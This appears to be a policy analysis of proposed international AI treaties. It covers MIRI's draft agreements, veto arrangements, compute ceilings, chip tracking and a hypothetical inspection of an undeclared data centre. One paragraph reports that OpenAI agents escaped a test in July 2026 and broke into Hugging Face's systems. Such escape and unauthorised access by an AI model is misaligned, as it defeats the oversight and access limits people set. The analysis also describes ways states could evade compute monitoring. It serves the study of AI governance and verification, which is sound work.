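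In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at a meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

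The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it works only if the state with the problem decides to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

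At the UN General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a convention on AI and Singapore proposed a framework convention, which normally sets general principles and leaves the details to later agreements. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for exploring whether the world needs a new AI institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked member states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by 2027. The Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December 2026, before a larger UN dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, but none of these meetings gives anyone a right to inspect.

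### The main proposals

Both detailed drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

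Both drafts ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept monitoring, but could carry out smaller runs freely. The 10²⁴ limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

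Both drafts rely on tracking chips to make these limits enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. As at the OPCW, routine monitoring of these facilities would not need a vote.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require developers above a computation threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. If the network could not pause a project over the objections of the institute in the developer's country, each government would in effect have a veto over decisions about its own companies.

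Under a 2023 proposal, an international organisation would certify countries, rather than individual companies, if their regulators hold civilian AI developers to a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips. Like the trade bans in older treaties, these restrictions would work best against countries that depend on others, in this case for AI or chips. They would put the least pressure on the United States and China. The proposal does not cover military AI.

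| Proposal | Who decides | What starts an inspection | What can follow a breach | Role of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, by consensus | Consensus of the two for a challenge inspection | Sanctions and visa bans, then measures to disrupt the project | No part in inspections, budget or appointments |
| If Anyone Builds It | Council of 15, by majority | 8 of 15 votes for a challenge inspection | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, attacks by individual states | Possible appeal before an attack |
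| International Agreements on AI Safety | Network of AI safety institutes | Computation above a threshold triggers audits | A pause in development | Not needed for a pause |
| Certification of countries | International certification body | Review of a country's regulation | Trade restrictions by certified countries | Not needed for trade restrictions |

These proposals are largely independent of the Security Council when judged by the same five questions as the older bodies. They differ much more in whether they give some states a veto of their own.

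### The veto in the US–China draft

The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. The council would adopt the budget, appoint the director-general and approve every challenge inspection. Because it would decide by consensus, either country could refuse an inspection of its own territory or overrule the technical body that does the monitoring. The council could admit more members, but each would get the same veto.

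Under this draft, either of the two founding powers could alone stop a challenge inspection of itself, whereas a suspected state at the OPCW has no vote on whether to stop one. No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has a veto, although Scher and colleagues say their council emulates that board.

The argument for these rules is that they should reflect who has power. No limit on AI can work without both the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept being outvoted on something so important. Under the draft, each country would also keep watching the other with its own intelligence services, so verification would not depend on the technical body alone. If one cheated, the other could resume its own AI development. This arrangement is closer to the US-Soviet missile treaties, in which the two sides checked each other directly, than to the OPCW.

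That argument is convincing for the relationship between the two leaders but much weaker for everyone else. Other members would have to accept inspections that Washington and Beijing could refuse, and would have no vote on the Executive Council, although it could invite some of them to its discussions. A government that doubts the good faith of Washington and Beijing would have little reason to join unless they threatened it with sanctions or offered it something valuable. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to do both if necessary.

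Under the draft, a veto can restrain a suspected violator as well as protect one. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Disagreement between the two countries therefore stops the run, much as disagreement in the Security Council restored sanctions on Iran through snapback. For challenge inspections, however, disagreement stops the inspection. The draft would be stronger if an inspection went ahead unless both countries voted to cancel it.

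Emergency measures have a similar flaw. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general could lower the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore end the change alone, as Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria with its veto.

Under the draft, only members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. If the two founders split the budget equally, either could withhold half of it. US arrears caused most of the OPCW's shortfall in 2026, even though the US share of that budget is much smaller than half.

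### A Security Council without the veto

The If Anyone Builds It treaty has a conference of all parties and a 15-member Executive Council. The council's seats are divided as on the Security Council, with five for that body's permanent members and ten for states elected for two years, but no member has a veto. Eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection, so eight of the ten elected members could order one in the United States or China even if all five permanent members voted against it.

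Still, members would have to approve each inspection, as under the nuclear test-ban treaty, so abstaining would help the suspected state. The draft also does not bar that state from voting. The council cannot meet without ten members, so the five permanent members could block a meeting by staying away and persuading one other member to do the same.

In some ways, the draft protects the agency's head and budget better than the US–China draft does. All parties would fund the agency on a scale based on the UN's, and the council could cap each state's share. But two thirds of the council could recall the director-general, and the text lists no grounds for recall. A director-general who annoyed powerful members would have little more legal protection than José Bustani had at the OPCW.

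The Security Council's permanent members accept having no veto on the IAEA Board, but the Board cannot order them to stop their own nuclear weapons programmes. The proposed AI agency could order a pause in an American or Chinese training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. This draft would require the permanent members to give up far more than they did at the IAEA, which makes it fairer than the US–China draft but harder to negotiate.

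The treaty keeps a veto only for amendments, which any single party can block, so the voting rules would be almost impossible to change later.

### From inspection to force

A challenge inspection under the If Anyone Builds It treaty would be faster than one by the OPCW. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call for an inspection, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host delay access for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive. Officials could also search people leaving the site, which OPCW inspectors may not do. This is a sensible addition because someone could carry a copy of a large model out on a portable drive.

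However, the inspected state must approve the members of the team. The agency would keep lists of inspectors whom states had already accepted, which would reduce but not eliminate the risk of refusal. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, though the council can change the cap by majority vote.

If the council decides that a state has broken the treaty, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence may also take such actions without the council's recommendation, and the council reviews them only afterwards.

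As a result, a state needs eight votes to have a suspicious data centre inspected but can bomb it without a vote. Under the draft, force is a last resort, and outside emergencies states are to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must also explain publicly what would end the attack. But in an emergency the attacker judges the evidence alone, and a mistaken strike could start a war before the review began. States that fear extinction will be tempted to act alone, and it would be better to give them a quick way to get an inspection than to authorise the strike.

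The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties can promise not to treat a strike as aggression, but under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over that promise, and it does not bind states outside the treaty. The Security Council therefore keeps the authority over the use of force that the draft is meant to bypass.

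The draft's most useful addition to the older treaties is its withdrawal rules. A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A state that complied would leave without the means to do what the treaty forbids, while refusing would put it in breach while it was still a member and give the others clear grounds to respond.

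Any order from a treaty body would still have to reach a company through its government, though this can work quickly. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone for 18 days. A treaty body could not have issued that order itself, and if the US government had been unwilling, the body would have had to penalise the United States instead.

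Taiwan poses a further problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI body could probably inspect Taiwan under a similar agreement if China consented, but the US–China draft would allow China to block this.

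### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

People who want an international AI agency often point to the IAEA as a model, though the comparison has well-known problems. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, make the general case that the world has governed global dangers before and must now do so for AI.

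AI experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas it was clear after 1945 that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Industry leaders are also divided, according to The Brussels Times. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

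Governments accept intrusive inspections only for dangers they take seriously. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) predicts that states will allow openness roughly in proportion to the risk they see. It notes that the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention to protect proprietary information, and AI companies guard their methods at least as closely.

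Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They accept that the political will for one is missing, so they also propose a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. The IAEA's history supports this approach. The agency opened in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it most of its inspection work, and many states joined because it offered them nuclear technology. An AI agency could likewise start by testing models and sharing the benefits of safe ones. Events may also narrow the disagreement. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel on AI called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control.

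**Software is hard to count.** The IAEA can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model leaves the original intact. The usual proposal is to count something else. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the nuclear system slowed the spread of weapons by controlling the materials they need, and presents this as a template for AI. Advanced chips are the obvious equivalent, because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that limits on advanced AI development can be open to verification and independent audit.

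A rough calculation suggests this would work well at first. An H100 chip can perform about 989 × 10¹² operations a second. A hidden cluster of 16 chips, running at half that speed, would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling after 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5) seconds, or about four years. Reaching it much faster would take hundreds or thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 27 times less, and the same hidden cluster could train it in under two months. The limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers. Both MIRI drafts therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to verify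 than a chip count. Inspectors would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and, in the If Anyone Builds It treaty, monitor where some researchers work. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA does this on a comparable scale.

Counting chips also does little about a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. If someone leaked such a model, no inspectorate could recall the copies. Counting chips therefore only partly answers the objection. It makes a treaty possible to verify for some years, but verification becomes harder the longer governments wait.

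Regroup Playbook rejects the nuclear comparison for a related reason. States restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life. The paper suggests learning from the UN's civil aviation agency, whose common rules have adapted to new aircraft for decades. That approach would suit everyday AI products well. It is less suited to a ban on training certain models, because several governments may think that breaking the ban would give them an advantage over their rivals, which flying unsafe airliners does not.

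North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the IAEA's findings, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs outside the NPT. The usual defence of the treaty is that more states would have built them without it, and for most purposes that is a good answer. But if MIRI is right that a single violation involving superintelligence could kill everyone, a similar system for AI would fail if it only slowed the technology's spread.

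Slow enforcement is another problem. The IAEA Board took almost 15 months after its 2025 finding against Iran to make a referral, and a company can train a model in far less time. Both MIRI drafts address this by letting the agency order a pause without a prior council vote, but in the US–China draft either founding power could veto the order.

**Powerful states rarely give up powerful weapons.** *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from the University of Oxford, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Chemical weapons fit this pattern because the states that gave them up had other ways to fight, including nuclear weapons in some cases. AI may have no such substitute, and a government that believes this will fear being overtaken more than it fears a penalty. The best counterargument is that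 an AI nobody can control is of little use as a weapon, even to whoever builds it. This gives each government a reason to stop building one, but only if it believes the others will stop too.

The Oxford analysis suggests reconsidering an idea from the 1940s, an international monopoly. One international project would develop the most advanced AI, and inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was doing so. This would require less intrusive monitoring, but states would give up more sovereignty. Vetoes would also be harder to resolve, because the founding powers would share control of the technology itself and would probably insist on a right to block its use.

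## Which design features carry over to an AI treaty body

A rule that stops hesitant governments from blocking an inspection works the same way whether inspectors look for nerve gas or computer chips. Other features of the OPCW and the IAEA depend on what they inspect. The IAEA can base a finding on missing kilograms of uranium, and the OPCW's members could outvote Russia without losing most of the world's chemical industry. An AI body would have different things to measure and much less time. It would also have to control private companies and keep two members it could hardly do without.

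### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors have the best chance of verifying compliance at data centres that a state has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check them: security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that rely on people need little preparation. States could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

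Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that on-site inspection, basic power monitoring and export controls are available now, but meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model still need research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access in the meantime. For example, they can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed.

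Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier record a digital fingerprint and the time of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If the operator can later show that its declared work matches this record, the verifier can be satisfied that the operator ran nothing else there. Scher and Thiergart suggest the cruder option of limiting connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to the outside could run a model that answers users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

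Companies will also want to protect their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could run tests without exposing private data. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

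According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the weakest point in verification is finding undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

The table lists these signs alongside the time that H100s running at half speed would need to reach three FLOP ceilings from published proposals.

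| Chips at the site | What is visible from outside | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside a small building | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

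Satellites could therefore help to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷, which permits very large models, but not one of 10²⁴. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would look like an ordinary building and reach the lower ceiling in just over three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection if its owner actively concealed it. Their estimate for visible sites rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

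A low ceiling therefore depends on tracking chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than looking for secret buildings. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

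Smugglers add to the problem. US authorities broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). That would be about 5,000 chips if they were all H100s at about $31,000 each.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that monitoring only large data centres would also encourage cheats to spread a training run over many small ones. Ansari reports that start-ups have already used computers on different continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is a modest size. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

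Limits on research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some aimed at secret projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

### Four years against six months

The OPCW suspended Syria's rights 49 months after the Ltamenah attacks of March 2017. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would double eight times, growing about 250-fold, if an AI treaty body took as long to penalize a breach. Computing power is only an input to AI capabilities, but capabilities also change quickly, on a cycle of 6 to 24 months according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

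Faster voting would have saved the OPCW a year at most, because its investigating team started work only in 2019 and reported in 2020. An AI treaty body would save more time by having investigators, a mandate and access agreements ready before the first case than by voting faster.

An AI treaty body would also need interim measures, which take effect before anyone has proved a breach, because suspending a state's vote after it has finished training a dangerous model does not remove the model. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors then check that the chips stay off. It is reasonable to give a secretariat this power. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, but a company can usually resume the run from a saved copy, whereas nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

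An AI treaty's rules would have to change faster than arms control treaties usually allow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the compute ceiling whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation. The ceiling would soon be out of date if each change needed a formal amendment. Instead, a technical committee could make the change, which would take effect automatically unless a large majority of the board objected.

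Verification technology may also arrive late. Ansari expects meters and off-switches built into chips to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread, so a programme that began in 2026 would finish around 2032 or later. Governments can impose these devices on the industry only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's pessimistic scenario that leverage erodes by about 2032.

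### Reaching private companies

The OPCW can inspect private chemical plants because its members have passed laws that require companies to admit inspectors. An AI treaty body could inspect private AI developers in the same way. This could address an objection that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes as common, which is that an "IAEA for AI" would have to deal with private developers.

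The main difference is that a company can move computing work abroad over a network, while a chemical plant stays where it is. A customer can also divide a job among several cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Ansari cites an analysis of BLOOM, an open language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In theory, its developers could have hidden the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. No cloud company would notice unless the companies shared records, so members would have to make them identify large customers and report each customer's total computing use to one place.

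Each member should pass the necessary laws before it joins. It could make accepting inspections and pause orders a condition of the licence to run a large data centre, and require its regulator to carry out an order within a day. The company would then have agreed to inspections before any dispute began. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks even full hardware inventories are unlikely until a central body can demand them. The treaty body would find it harder to obtain direct power over companies, which Euratom has, because few governments outside a close political union would grant it.

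An AI treaty body would be harder to staff than existing treaty bodies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI body could operate without such a limit and borrow specialists from national AI institutes, but it would need rules to stop inspectors from moving straight to a company they had inspected.

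### Two members the treaty cannot lose

Gomes cites 2025 data showing that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters, and China about 15%. If the other members outvoted the United States and it left, the treaty would cover only about a quarter of that performance, or about a tenth if China left too.

Concentration also helps, as Scher and Thiergart note, because fewer governments have to agree before a treaty covers most of the world's AI chips. But majority voting at the OPCW works partly because no single member is indispensable, and that is not true for AI.

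One compromise would be to require at least one of the two leading powers to support any severe penalty. Smaller states could not then outvote both, and neither power could protect itself alone, because its rival would often be glad to vote against it. The two powers could still agree to shield each other, so the requirement should not apply to inspections or to publishing what inspectors find.

The two powers would also watch each other with their own satellites, and past US–Soviet treaties prohibited interference with this kind of monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in the 33 treaties they studied, all in bilateral agreements. They recommend protecting national monitoring in a multilateral AI treaty too.

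### How well the other features transfer

The IAEA reserves board seats for the most advanced nuclear states, and the same method would suit an AI treaty body, with seats reserved for the states with the most computing power. Countries that make essential equipment, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, should also have seats because the body would need their help to restrict supplies. The board's voting rules, however, would need to include the protection for the leading powers described above.

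The design feature that carries over best is the OPCW's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the board object. The rule depends on governments that would rather not take sides declining to vote against an inspection, and they would behave much the same over AI. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting unusual readings from a monitoring network trigger one automatically.

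Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a smelter, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States. The treaty could require two independent signs for a trigger to apply, such as high power use and a gap in the chip register.

Funding could work better for an AI treaty body than it does for the OPCW, because AI companies want chips and could pay to register them. A yearly fee of €10 on each of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would raise about €200 million, more than twice the OPCW's budget. Chip makers could collect the first payment when they sell the chips, so the money would not have to pass through national treasuries. The United States could still forbid its chip companies to take part, so the body would also need a reserve.

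A finding of non-compliance needs a breach that inspectors can measure. Nobody can measure an AI capability as the IAEA measures uranium, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns against copying the IAEA's form "without its epistemic foundation". Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is still at an early stage. Findings should therefore rest on undeclared chips, refused access or a training run above the ceiling, rather than a judgement that a model is dangerous. Such findings are easier to defend, but Baker and colleagues caution that a state can follow a technical rule without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address.

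Attribution would usually be easier than in Syria, because an undeclared data centre stands on some state's territory. But the operator may be foreign, the customer may be in a third country, and the host government may not know the chips are there, so the treaty should expressly allow the secretariat to name the operator and customer as well as the host. A leaked model would be harder to attribute because, as Ansari notes, people can strip or forge the data that shows its origin.

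Suspension did Syria little harm, because the OPCW seldom decides anything that affects a member's economy. An AI board that regularly adjusted the computing ceiling would be setting rules for its members' largest companies, so a vote on the board would matter more. Suspension might therefore put more pressure on a medium-sized state, but one of the two leading powers could respond by threatening to leave.

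### Benefits the body could withhold

The table compares four benefits that an AI body could withhold, by who controls each and how easily a violator could do without it.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Main weakness | If the violator is the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designers, manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, and ASML | Delivered chips keep working | Others can withhold parts and machines, but it can retaliate |
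| Safety research | Government institutes and AI companies | Withholding it may make the violator's AI more dangerous | It keeps its own research and may stop sharing |
| Access to models | Developers and cloud companies, mainly American and Chinese | Downloaded models remain available | Little effect |
| Recognition of safety certificates | Each importing country | Secret and military projects need no certificate | It loses foreign customers |

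Withholding chips is the strongest way to put pressure on most countries, but it may only slow a determined state. Gomes points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025 despite severe American export restrictions.

The body could also penalise a violator through the chips it already has, if they contained an off-switch. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Governments would worry about who controlled the licences, since whoever did could disable another country's data centres. Several governments could share that control, but nobody has worked out the arrangement in detail.

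Withholding safety research from a violator would usually be a mistake, because other members benefit if the violator's AI is less likely to get out of control. The body should keep sharing any safety research that does not also make models more capable, much as the IAEA kept safety projects in Iran when it cut other aid.

A company can easily withdraw access to models that customers use through its servers, but no one can withdraw an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and ordinary computers can run some of the smaller ones. A violator would therefore lose only the best closed models.

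Members would refuse to import AI products without a safety certificate confirming that the developer had met the treaty's rules. This is the most useful measure against a supplier, because buyers enforce it and even a country that dominates the production of chips and models wants to sell them abroad. But buyers would have to give up products they may be unable to replace, and some would probably ask for exemptions.

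Certificates are also not enough on their own. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield compares a related proposal with the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, and notes that no non-proliferation regime backs those bodies. Belfield's proposed AI agency would monitor safeguards and share the benefits of AI, which a government would risk losing if it cheated.

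### A hypothetical case: an undeclared data centre

The states, votes and deadlines in this example are invented. A treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and has a governing board of 30. The treaty's chip register shows that 12,000 H100s sold to a company in State A never reached the data centre named in the sales papers. Satellite images show new cooling towers beside a small warehouse.

State A sits on the board, and so does State B, a great power that supplies A's chips. When the board votes on an inspection, 17 members support it, four oppose it (including A and B) and nine abstain.

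| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | No inspection: any of the four opponents can block it |
| Two thirds of all members | 20 votes in favour | No inspection: three votes short |
| Inspection unless three quarters of all members object | 23 objections to stop it | Inspection goes ahead: only four objections |

Under the third rule, the inspection would go ahead even if all nine abstainers joined the opponents. The treaty then applies graduated penalties, and most of the heavier ones need more votes.

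| Step | Deadline | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A explains by day 3 | Secretariat | Inspectors confirm A's explanation |
| Interim measures: A switches off the chips | Day 4 | Secretariat, unless 23 board members object | Inspectors register the chips and can monitor them, or find no breach within 30 days of full access |
| Published finding | Board votes by day 40 | Majority of votes cast | A accounts for all 12,000 chips and their past use |
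| Suspension of A's vote and offices | Day 70, if A has not complied | Two thirds of votes cast | A regains its vote when it gives full access, and its offices when the finding ends |
| Chip restrictions | Day 100, if A has still not complied | Two thirds of all members | Members resume sales in stages as A passes monthly inspections for six months |

The 30-day limit on interim measures protects A from an endless investigation. Only days when inspectors have full access count toward the limit, so A cannot get its chips back by stalling. If the inspectors find no breach, the body should compensate the company for the lost time.

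With the same votes, the board adopts the finding by 17 to 4. It also suspends A, because 17 is 81% of the votes cast. But it cannot restrict chip sales unless three abstainers vote in favor.

At half speed, the 12,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about 20 days. If the run began when the case opened, switching off the chips on day 4 would stop it in time. The finding on day 40 would come almost three weeks too late, and the remaining steps could only penalise A and encourage it to cooperate. If the run had begun three weeks before anyone noticed the missing chips, even the interim measures would come too late. The register therefore has to flag a missing delivery within days.

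State B has no veto, but it can still protect A. To defeat the finding, it would have to persuade all nine abstainers and two supporters to vote no, producing a 15–15 tie. To block the suspension, it would need only five of the abstainers to vote no. To prevent chip restrictions, it would only have to keep the abstainers from changing their votes. Even if the restrictions passed, B's government would have to stop its own companies from selling to A. If it refused, other suppliers could still stop selling to A, but A would keep its main source.

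If B were the violator, its position would be even stronger, because it could turn inspectors away and only its own authorities could switch off the chips. Refusing inspectors would count as a breach, so the board could publish a finding without waiting for day 40. Other members could then stop recognising B's safety certificates and withhold memory and chip-making machines. These measures would hurt B over months or years, but the training run would finish in less than three weeks.
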